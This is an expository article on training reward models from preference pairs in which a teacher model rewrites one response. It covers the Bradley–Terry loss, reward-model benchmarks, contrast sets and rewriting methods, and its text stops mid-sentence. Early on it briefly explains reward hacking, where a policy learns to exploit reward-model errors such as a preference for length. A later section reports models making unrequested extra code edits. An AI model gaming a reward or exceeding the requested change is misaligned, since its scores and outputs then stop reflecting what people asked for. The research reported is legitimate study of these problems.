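# Training reward models on response pairs made by a teacher model's rewrites

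## How reward models learn from pairs of responses

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, with higher scores for responses that people, or a stronger language model, would prefer. Chatbot developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. They train it on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. The two responses usually come from separate runs of one model or from two different models, which makes them an unrelated pair. A stronger model, the teacher, can instead edit one response into a slightly better or worse version, which makes a matched pair. Which kind of pair trains the better reward model depends on what a model can learn from a comparison.

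### What the scores are for

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Because the reward model has learned from pairs that reflect human preferences, it can score as many responses as the training run needs in place of human raters.

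The other common use, best-of-N sampling, involves no further training. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), for example, used N = 64. One reward model can serve both purposes, as in *UltraFeedback* (2023), an early project on large-scale feedback from AI models.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favor responses with high scores, so errors in a reward model do more harm than errors in an ordinary classifier. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, best-of-64 will tend to pick a long answer from the batch, and reinforcement learning will teach the policy to write at length. The score then rises while quality stays flat or falls, which is called reward hacking.

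For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model, since a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such simple rules often cannot capture more complex human preferences, so developers still need reward models for those.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number for each response. This scalar kind is still the standard choice for training on preference pairs. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with a newer kind, the generative reward model, which writes out a rationale before it names the better of two responses.

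The training method goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(chosen) and r(rejected) for the two scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the probability that the chosen response wins as exp(r(chosen)) divided by the sum of exp(r(chosen)) and exp(r(rejected)). Dividing through by the numerator turns this into a function of the gap between the scores:

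P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, and the pairs the model gets most wrong have the strongest effect.

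The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own, and training does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. The label records which response is better but not how much better, which is called the pair's quality margin. A response preferred because of a comma therefore counts the same as one preferred because it is true. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the loss for ignoring this difference in strength. The label also doesn't record why a response was preferred, so the model can lower the loss by using any property that separates chosen from rejected responses often enough, whether or not the person or teacher had that property in mind.

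Direct policy training uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model. A DPO experiment therefore shows how a set of pairs affects a policy, but is only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on them.

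### The usual recipe for AI-labelled pairs

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a language model now labels much preference data instead. Zhou and colleagues describe the standard procedure before presenting their changes to it. The procedure uses several candidate models from different families and of different sizes, so that their responses vary in style and quality. Each candidate answers every prompt. For each prompt, the teacher model compares two randomly drawn answers and decides which is better. Bradley–Terry training then uses these pairs unchanged.

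The method scales well. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. Human annotators labeled a small early portion, and language models labeled the rest, guided by the human labels. The reward models trained on this set use only the Bradley–Terry loss, and in mid-2025 they led seven benchmarks.

Answers written independently by a large model and a small one rarely differ in correctness alone. One may run to four paragraphs under headings while the other is a sentence and a half. Zhou and colleagues name length, formatting and linguistic style as the usual discrepancies. These differences do harm mainly because they are correlated with which answer is chosen. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, examined the data used to train judge models (language models that pick the better of two responses)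 and found that most of the preferred responses came from GPT-4, which tends to write at length. Chosen responses were therefore longer than rejected ones, and judges trained on such data did badly when the shorter answer was right.

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data without making a response better. Reward models learn such features because using them lowers the loss. In a hypothetical dataset where the longer response is chosen in 70 percent of pairs, a model that always scores the longer response 0.85 higher, and ignores everything else, lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.61. Counting words is far easier than checking facts, so a model can make that gain early in training.

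*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used an existing reward model to score three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but only lowered the score to 4.47. A third answer kept the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. The added clause raised the score by 0.19, about twenty times as much as the error had lowered it.

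Length was the first of these features to be studied closely. Researchers had long known that RLHF makes responses longer, and had mostly attributed this to PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) traced it to the reward models, whose scores correlated very strongly with length. The problem has persisted in later models, and Chen and colleagues still list verbosity and formatting as the shortcuts to suppress. They add that length or layout counts as a real difference when the prompt asks for it. For example, a user who wants a two-line summary has good reason to reject a page.

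### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. Earlier work relied on held-out human preferences, where annotators disagree so often that accuracy reaches at most 60 to 70 percent. RewardBench uses 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response and a checkable reason for preferring the chosen one. The Chat section mostly pairs a strong response with a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard contains trick questions and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt. Safety covers when to refuse and when not to, and Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. A reward model is correct on a pair when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

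Scores on RewardBench are now hard to interpret. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with gains on other tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

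The newer version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025), uses mostly unseen prompts from real users. Five of its six sections set one correct response against three incorrect ones, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25 percent. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The sixth section, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a reward model's scores for "red" and "green" are closer together than its scores for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it does not fit a choice of one best response in four. Malik and colleagues also warn against simply choosing the top-scoring reward model for RLHF, since a policy can do markedly worse when its reward model comes from a different family of base models.

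reWordBench reuses the original RewardBench items and changes their wording or layout. Wu and colleagues applied 28 alterations that should leave the ranking of the two responses intact, among them paraphrases, typing errors, quotation marks around both texts and shorter variable names in code. The measure is the drop in accuracy. One alteration exposed a spurious feature in the benchmark itself. In every mathematics item the chosen response put its final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame, and the rejected response put its answer under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from above 95 percent to 73, so part of the original score had come from the frame and not from the arithmetic. Of seven scalar-type reward models, the most accurate on the unaltered items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. A small drop is no merit by itself,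 though, since a model that guessed at random would have nothing to lose.

EvalBiasBench, which Park and colleagues published alongside OffsetBias, is a set of 80 handmade cases of six types in which the wrong response is superficially attractive. In the length cases the wrong response is longer, and in the concreteness cases it cites figures or authorities. In the other four types, the wrong response invents content for a text the user forgot to attach, continues a passage when the user asked for something else, answers a question contained in the passage instead of doing what the user asked, or repeats a familiar saying when the prompt called for a twist on it. Outside the length cases, Park and colleagues kept the longer response under twice the length of the shorter one to limit the effect of length on the results. One popular reward model of the time got every concreteness case right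 but only 41 percent of the length cases. The set is too small for fine comparisons, since there are only 17 length cases and each one moves that score by about six points.

RM-Bench separates substance from style most directly. GPT-4o wrote most of its responses, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't identify the better answer by recognizing the output of a stronger model. For the chat items, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. Each response exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type). Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the normal setting, both responses have the same style. In the easy setting the chosen response has the more elaborate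 style, and in the hard setting the rejected one does. A hard chat item can pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a wrong one of nearly 500.

Each comparison has two responses, so random guessing would score 50 percent in all three settings. A score well below 50 percent means that something is leading the model to choose the wrong response. The first two rows below follow from the design of the test, and the other two are measured.

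| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by content alone, without error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ranks by elaborate style alone | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best average in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Small model trained by the usual AI-labelling recipe, 2026 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |

Better data have since raised the top scores on RM-Bench. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series averages 82.6 across the settings, compared with 70.1 for the 2024 leader. Many of the benchmark's responses were made by editing, so they somewhat resemble matched training pairs. This matters when judging high scores from models trained on such pairs.

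The last row comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model on unrelated pairs with GPT-4o as the teacher. Its scores are close to those of a model that judges almost entirely by style. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the hard score rose only from 13.6 to 19.8. The same small model reached 43.2 when its training pairs came from an existing labeled preference dataset, so its size cannot explain the 13.6.

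## What makes two responses closely matched

Two responses are called a "matched pair" when one is a rewrite of the other, however similar they are. If the teacher replaces every sentence, the rewrite can differ from the original in as many ways as an unrelated response would. How closely the two match depends on three properties that are easy to confuse.

Three properties describe how closely two responses match. The first is closeness of text, or how much wording and layout they share, which a program can measure by comparing the two strings. The second is the quality margin, or how much better the chosen response is, which a person or a model has to judge. The third is isolation, or whether the responses differ in only one attribute, such as correctness, tone or length. Developers want isolation from a matched pair, and shared text is mainly a way to get it.

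The table shows how the three can differ. Each row has two answers to a question about how to get the last element of a Python list called L.

| Chosen | Rejected | Text | Quality margin | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can use L[-1] to access the last element of a list. | You can use L[0] to access the last element of a list. | Close | Large | Correctness |
| You can use **L[-1]** to access the last element of a non-empty list. | You can use L[-1] to access the last element of a list. | Close | Small | Precision and bold type |
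| Vous pouvez utiliser L[-1] pour accéder au dernier élément d'une liste. (The user asked for an answer in French.) | You can use L[-1] to access the last element of a list. | Far apart | Large | Language |
| You can use L[-1] to access the last element of a list. | Python counts negative indices from the end, so -1 gives the last item. | Far apart | Small | Wording, amount of explanation, presence of code |

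The first pair comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the other three are variations on it. Python numbers list elements from zero, so L[0] returns the first element and the rejected answer is wrong. The edit in the second row is also short, but it changes two things. Adding "non-empty" improves the answer, because L[-1] fails on an empty list, while the bold type is only decorative. In the third row, every ordinary word differs, but the answers differ in only one attribute.

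Two responses are closely matched when one is an edit of the other that changes a single attribute and keeps as much of the text as that change allows. Closely matched pairs can have large or small quality margins, and a developer may want either or a mix.

### Measuring closeness of text

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning L[0] into L[-1] takes two steps, inserting a hyphen and replacing 0 with 1. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the distance between the two full answers is also 2. Longer texts tend to have larger distances, so researchers often divide the distance by the length of the longer text, which here gives 2/55, or about 0.04. They can also count whole words or tokens instead of characters, and the two answers are then one substitution apart.

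Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Each of the two answers has 12 distinct words. They share 11, and together they use 13, so the similarity is 11/13, or 0.85. The two answers in the last row of the table share only "the" and "last" out of 22 distinct words, which gives 0.09.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. Changing "is now safe" to "is not safe" reverses the meaning by editing one character, while replacing "begin" with "start" edits several and changes almost nothing. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order, so "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris" score a perfect 1. The measures can show that a teacher left most of a response alone, but not that the remaining difference is the right one.

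Zhou and colleagues measure closeness and margin separately. They keep a pair only if its edit distance and the gap between the teacher's two quality scores each exceed a minimum. The minimum distance is meant to confirm that the teacher made a meaningful change, but it can also exclude very close pairs. If the distance is in characters, their L[0] example would fail any minimum of 2 or more, even though its quality margin is about as large as a one-sentence answer can have.

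### Counterfactual reviews and contrast sets

Learning from near-identical examples is much older than reward models. Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". The pair shows that speakers of the language treat the two sounds as distinct.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the idea to training data for text classifiers. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Many edits changed only a few words. For example, a worker changed one of the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. To turn praise into criticism, workers put sarcastic quotation marks around words like "deep" or added an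 adjective such as "predictable".

The team then trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on other reviews in both versions. The classifiers included a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions, and BERT, a larger network already trained on a large amount of text. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
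|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The Bi-LSTM had learned so little about opinions that changing a few words in a review cut its accuracy to near chance. Doubling the number of original reviews in its training data barely helped, while adding the edited versions raised its accuracy on edited reviews by 36 points. BERT had less room to improve, and it scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews than it did after training on the same number of unedited ones. Training on edited reviews could be expected to help on edited test reviews, so results on other text are more informative. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1 percent after training with the edited versions and 80.0 percent after training on 3,400 originals. Looser edits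 can work better than small ones, as Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in some settings in *NeuroCounterfactuals*.

These classifiers saw each review on its own, with its own label. A reward model compares the two versions directly within one loss, which makes the pairing tighter. But the editing task is the same in both cases, and the experiment shows that the words "nothing unnecessary" define an edit only loosely. Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between the positions that each had changed. It averaged 25.5 percent overall, 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens, and 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. Two people with the same instructions mostly changed different words, so a text usually has many small edits that would satisfy the instructions and no single minimal one.

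*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used similar edits for testing. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew the material well, usually the people who had built the dataset, made small edits to test items, most of which changed the right answer. In one item, "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" became "before she was picked", which reversed the order of two events. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8 percent on the original items to 84.2 percent on the edited ones. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, a strong model of the time fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People scored 94.3 on the original film reviews and 93.9 on the edited ones, so the edits had not made the items harder for them.

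Gardner and colleagues also formally define a contrast set around an item x as a sample of items x′ for which d(x, x′) < ε, where d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. They leave d unspecified because they found it more useful to let experts judge what counts as similar but meaningfully different. Their examples show why a fixed limit would be awkward. Reversing the order of two events took a one-word change, but reversing the opinion in a film review took at least five separate changes because that opinion ran through the whole text.

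### Cases that strain the definition

Two worked solutions can still fit the definition when an early mistake in one makes all the later lines differ. Suppose a train covers 60 km in 45 minutes, and the rejected response converts 45 minutes to 0.45 hours. It then calculates a speed of 133 km/h and a time of 1.5 hours for a 200 km journey. The correct figures are 0.75 hours, 80 km/h and 2.5 hours. The teacher has to change every line to fix this one mistake. If it corrects only the first line, the rewrite contradicts itself, and the pair compares two faulty responses.

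*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines two program bugs as independent if fixing one neither adds nor removes edits that the other requires. In the train problem, the later numbers depend on the first, so correcting them is part of the same edit. In a mathematical proof, an early error may make the whole approach unworkable. The only repair is then a different proof, so no close match exists. Adding an error near the end of a correct proof would produce a close pair, but the pair would show a different kind of error.

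Refusals fail the isolation requirement. If the original response explains in twelve numbered steps how to get into a neighbour's email account and the better response is a two-sentence refusal, the two share hardly any text, and length, layout and tone all change along with the decision to comply. Careful editing can't separate these changes, because a refusal wouldn't include the twelve steps. A teacher could keep the steps and redirect them toward recovering the user's own account. That holds length and layout roughly constant, but it trains the reward model to prefer a safe alternative without teaching it when an outright refusal is better.

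A dull essay is harder still to correct, because its dullness has many causes spread throughout the text, including word choice, sentence rhythm and weak examples. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) distinguishes minimal edits, which correct only what is clearly wrong, from fluency edits, which also make the text read better. Livening up an essay requires fluency edits throughout.

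In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) studied the comparable task of making arguments more appropriate for a discussion. They found that language models often scatter edits across the text and noticeably change its meaning, while people group dependent changes into self-contained edits that preserve the meaning. They trained a model to edit as people do, and after several rounds of editing its arguments were nearly as appropriate as full rewrites. This suggests that small edits can add up to a large improvement, though by then much of the text may have changed. For an essay, a developer may have to choose between a close pair with a small difference in quality and a distant pair with a large one.

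### Whether models keep their edits small

Even when a small edit would be enough to improve a response, the pair is closely matched only if the teacher keeps its edit small. The best-known test of this in preference data is CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer with minimal revision. For comparison, they built three other sets of pairs from the same prompts and measured how similar the chosen and rejected responses were in each set.

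| How the two responses arose | Average Jaccard similarity (percent) | Average Levenshtein distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and the teacher's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Two answers from the same model | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Answers from different models | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| One answer and a stronger model's fresh answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that CLAIR gives the best contrasts "by a wide margin". That holds against the last two rows, at least for Jaccard similarity. But running Llama twice gave pairs almost as similar as those GPT-4-turbo made by editing. The edited pairs share only 4 percentage points more of their vocabulary and are 12 percent closer in edit distance. An edit distance of 1,108 characters, or roughly 180 English words, is also hardly minimal.

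The two measures disagree about the third row, where answers from different models share the least vocabulary but have a smaller edit distance than two answers from one model. A likely reason is that the answers from different models were shorter. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so short texts have low distances even when they have nothing in common. Average raw Levenshtein distance is therefore a poor way to compare datasets whose responses differ in length.

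One published CLAIR revision corrected an answer that had counted two Paris restaurants in a table instead of three. It also reworded nearly every sentence, added a percentage, dropped a closing question and praised Paris as a culinary capital. These extra changes are partly due to the prompt, which asked GPT-4-turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together rather than isolate one attribute. This makes it hard to credit closeness alone for the good results of policies trained on these pairs.

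Prose offers no way of knowing how small an edit could have been. Program code does, because a researcher can break a working program in a known place and use tests to check the repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. Half of the repairs needed a change to a single token, and over 90 percent needed at most two. The study measures excess editing as

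excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(known repair, broken code)

where d is Levenshtein distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of 0 means that the model changed no more than necessary.

Across 50 model settings, a plain request to fix the function produced an average excess of 0.195 among repairs that passed the tests. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered it to 0.131. For a function of average length, that is a drop from about 21 unneeded token changes to about 14. The known repairs average fewer than two token changes. The share of functions repaired rose slightly, from 81.5 to 83.7 percent.

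Excess varied widely between models. With the added instruction, it was 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.16 for GPT-5.5. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines of input checks and other processing that no test required. About 64 percent of the most heavily over-edited repairs similarly contained new validation or fallback code. Some large edits were legitimate alternatives, however. An annotator inspected 100 repairs with high excess and found unnecessary changes in about 82 percent of the clear cases.

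Chai and colleagues found the same tendency using precision, which is roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. They told every model to make minimal edits. On programs with one to four single-line bugs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 71.8 percent precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1 percent of programs, but its precision was only 39.7 percent. These figures are somewhat low because the researchers had first removed the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly. On a second set with longer bugs, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8 percent. Without the instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points. Letting models try again after seeing test results helped them fix more bugs but did not make their edits more precise.

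A stricter instruction can reduce the excess more than a polite one. Zhu and colleagues tried several wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 when it was asked to keep as much of the code as possible, 0.035 when it was asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it was allowed to change at most three lines. The model repaired between 79 and 81 percent of the functions with every wording. A three-line limit suits a one-line bug, but it would have prevented a coherent correction of a longer version of the train problem.

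## How a teacher model writes the counterpart

A teacher model must identify what is wrong with a response to improve it. Developers can show it a better answer to the same prompt, tell it which qualities to change, or let it find the faults without help. They also decide whether the teacher improves the weaker response or makes the stronger one worse.

### Repair with a better answer alongside

RM-Distiller (Zhou et al., January 2026) starts with the usual method for making unrelated pairs. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 10,000 prompts. The teacher, GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, then compares two answers by rating each from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The lower-rated answer becomes the rejected response, which the teacher then repairs.

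The teacher also writes its own answer to the prompt. In a new request, it then receives the prompt, its own answer under the heading "preferred", and the rejected response under the heading "non-preferred". It must first explain why the rejected response is worse and how to improve it, then write a modified version. The instructions require it to keep the original structure and minimize the edit distance. The teacher puts the explanation and the modified response in separate marked blocks so that a program can extract the response.

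In the Python example, a small model has answered that L[0] gives the last element of a list. The teacher's own answer explains that negative indices count from the end and that -1 is the last item. This answer shares little wording with the rejected response and doesn't contain the expression L[-1]. Comparing the two still shows that the index is wrong, so the teacher changes L[0] to L[-1], using the fact from its own answer but none of the phrasing, and leaves the rest of the small model's sentence alone.

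The teacher does not use the small model's answer that won the first comparison when it repairs the losing one. The winning answer stays in its original pair, and the final training set combines these unrelated pairs with the repaired ones. One prompt can therefore contribute two comparisons with the same rejected response, one against another small model's answer and one against its own corrected version. A filter drops repairs that changed nothing or raised the teacher's score too little, so at least half of the pairs are still unrelated. The training data therefore still includes differences in length and layout, and RM-Distiller's results come from training on both kinds of pairs.

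The prompt treats the teacher's own answer as better than the rejected response, and no step compares the two. That is usually safe when GPT-4o corrects a model with 7 billion parameters. But when the small model is right and the teacher is wrong, the prompt has the teacher explain a fault that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues also want the repaired response to match the quality of the teacher's own answer while staying close to the original. The teacher can do both when the fault is a wrong index, but the two goals conflict when the whole response lacks substance. Closeness then takes priority, because the prompt's only firm requirements concern structure and edit distance.

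Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, had already used a better answer as a guide when preparing pairs for direct policy training. In their "bridging" step, the teacher, a version of GPT-4, reads the prompt and both responses from an existing preference pair, then edits the rejected response using the chosen one as a reference. It should change only the dispreferred tokens, meaning the parts that got the response rejected. The edited version replaces the chosen response in the pair, and the policy trains only on this new pair.

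The request depends on the task. For mathematics and factual questions, the chosen response is a known correct solution, and the rejected one comes from the model in training. The teacher must correct any mistakes in the rejected solution so that it agrees with the correct one, change as few words as possible, and return only the corrected text. If the solution is good enough, the teacher returns "None". This option removed 31 percent of the factual question pairs and 43 percent of the mathematics pairs, which would otherwise have marked an adequate solution as rejected.

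For open-ended instructions, the pairs come from UltraFeedback. The prompt labels the first response as the one humans prefer, although AI models supplied the UltraFeedback ratings. The teacher's task is to improve the second response with minimal changes, keeping as much of its correct content as possible. Repairing about 61,000 responses this way cost an estimated $876 at then-current prices, or 1.4 cents each.

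As with CLAIR, asking for minimal changes made the paired responses more similar, but these repairs were still not very small. Jiang and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third group, the average distance fell from 0.73 before bridging to 0.56 after it.

RM-Distiller cites bridging and applies the same idea to reward models, but the teacher writes the reference answer itself. This makes the reference less informative than a known solution to a mathematics problem, which can contain something the teacher could not have worked out. Writing an answer first may still help the teacher notice what the rejected response lacks, and the teacher can do this for every prompt, even when nobody has a trusted answer.

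### Rewriting to a label chosen in advance

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order of writing and labelling. A language model first writes one response. The procedure then picks a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second response to fit it. If the label is "less preferred", the first response becomes the chosen one and the second becomes the rejected one.

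One dataset contains questions with passages from Wikipedia. To produce a worse answer, the teacher model (Google's PaLM 2-L in the main experiments) reads the question, the passages, a human-written reference answer and the first response. A guideline describes three aspects of quality: relevance and coherence, factuality, and completeness. The model selects a few of these aspects and writes a response that is worse on them. For summaries of Reddit posts, the aspects include coverage and accuracy, so a worse summary might leave out the poster's main problem and misstate the outcome.

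Shen and colleagues want the second response to be sufficiently distinct from the first, and their prompt for worse answers does not ask for small changes. They also see variety as an advantage of naming several aspects. The two responses are therefore matched, but not necessarily closely. The procedure also leaves differences in length, and on the question-answering data the chosen response was usually longer than the rejected one.

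Shen and colleagues fix the label first because comparing finished responses is error-prone when each is better in some respect. One answer may be more complete and the other more accurate, and a model that labels the pair has to weigh the two. Making a given answer less complete is easier. They support this with a formula for how far generated pairs depart from ordinary ones. For a prompt x, a first response y₁ and a second response y₂, it compares two probabilities:

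β = Pr(y₂ | x, y₁, label, instructions) / Pr(y₂ | x)

β is the probability that the model writes y₂ when it follows the RMBoost instructions, divided by the probability that it writes y₂ as an ordinary answer to the prompt. Training on RMBoost pairs then amounts to training on ordinary, correctly labelled pairs with each pair's loss multiplied by β. The closer β is to 1, the less the generated data distort the training. RMBoost pairs had a median β closer to 1 than pairs from RLCD, an earlier method in which a model is instructed to write one good response and one bad one.

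The argument has a gap. The full ratio also divides by the probability that the label is correct for the two responses. Shen and colleagues cancel this term because a developer can present each pair in either order, but swapping the order does not change which response is better. If the model was supposed to damage an answer and failed, the probability that the label is correct is close to zero, and the full ratio becomes very large. The formula therefore describes what RMBoost gains when rewrites match their labels, but not how often they do.

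β is a poor guide to how much closely matched pairs distort training. It measures resemblance to ordinary pairs, which contain the differences in length and style that small edits are meant to remove. A model that answers the same prompt again will almost never repeat its first answer with one fact altered, so a small edit has a tiny denominator and a huge β. The closest pairs therefore count as the most distorting by this measure.

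An optional last step has a language model judge the finished pairs and discards those where its judgment contradicts the preset label. This removed about 25 percent of the RMBoost pairs but under 5 percent of the RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues think RLCD does better here because it changes only one aspect at a time. When a rewrite can alter several qualities at once, it can again be hard to say which response is better. Some of the disagreement may be the judge's error, but a quarter is a high rate for a method intended to avoid wrong labels.

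### Using the edit to locate the fault

A repaired response also shows where the original went wrong. A program can align the two versions with the Levenshtein algorithm and list the tokens that the teacher replaced, inserted or deleted. Several projects have used such edits to train a policy with feedback on individual tokens instead of whole responses.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, did this for mathematics and question answering with a method called RLMEC. They collected wrong solutions from the model they wanted to train. For each one, they gave the teacher, Claude 2, the question, a correct solution and the wrong solution. The teacher identified the earliest wrong step, counting each sentence as a step, and then rewrote the solution from that point on. In the train problem,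 the earliest wrong step is the conversion of minutes to hours. The prompt included handmade examples in which very few tokens changed.

Chen and colleagues used the results to train a smaller model to do the same two tasks. They call it a generative reward model, but they trained it to produce corrections from wrong solutions, not with the Bradley–Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, it takes a solution from the policy and assigns each token a probability p of appearing at that point in the corrected version. The token's reward is p − 0.5, clipped to a range that depends on whether the solution is correct. For a wrong solution the range is −0.1 to 0, so a token with p = 0.2 receives −0.1 and one with p = 0.9 receives 0. For a correct solution the range is 0 to 0.5, so the same probabilities give 0 and 0.4. The model needs a correct solution as input, so it can only help with prompts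 whose solutions are known.

The policy also learns to imitate the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the tokens the rewrite replaced or added. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the full method raised average accuracy from 58.9 to 62.1 percent on four question-answering tests and from 37.0 to 38.2 percent on four mathematics tests. Standard PPO lowered both averages. But fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, on a set that included the rewritten solutions, already reached 60.9 and 38.1 percent. Tests on a 13-billion-parameter model further separate the effects of the components. The questions cover common sense in ECQA, school science in ARC, and mathematics in GSM8K and MMLU.

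| Training of the 13-billion-parameter model | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitating the rewritten solutions | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning without token-level rewards | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning with token-level rewards | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
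| Token-level rewards without imitation | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Training the model to imitate the teacher's rewrites accounts for at least half of the improvement on every test. Token-level rewards add at most 0.7 points, and without imitation they make the model much worse at mathematics. Most of the benefit came from learning from corrected solutions, and relatively little from knowing which tokens the teacher had changed.

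Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to ordinary reward modelling in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. They had Claude 2 edit the less preferred responses in AlpacaFarm, a simulated environment for RLHF research, and used the edited versions as the chosen responses. They prompted Claude to make targeted improvements while keeping most of the text, and Claude did not use the original preferred response as a guide. They assume that every edit is an improvement.

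Their token-level reward model gives each token a reward, and the response's score is the average of these rewards. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the two averages. If the versions have the same length T and the unchanged tokens receive the same reward in both, those tokens cancel out, which leaves

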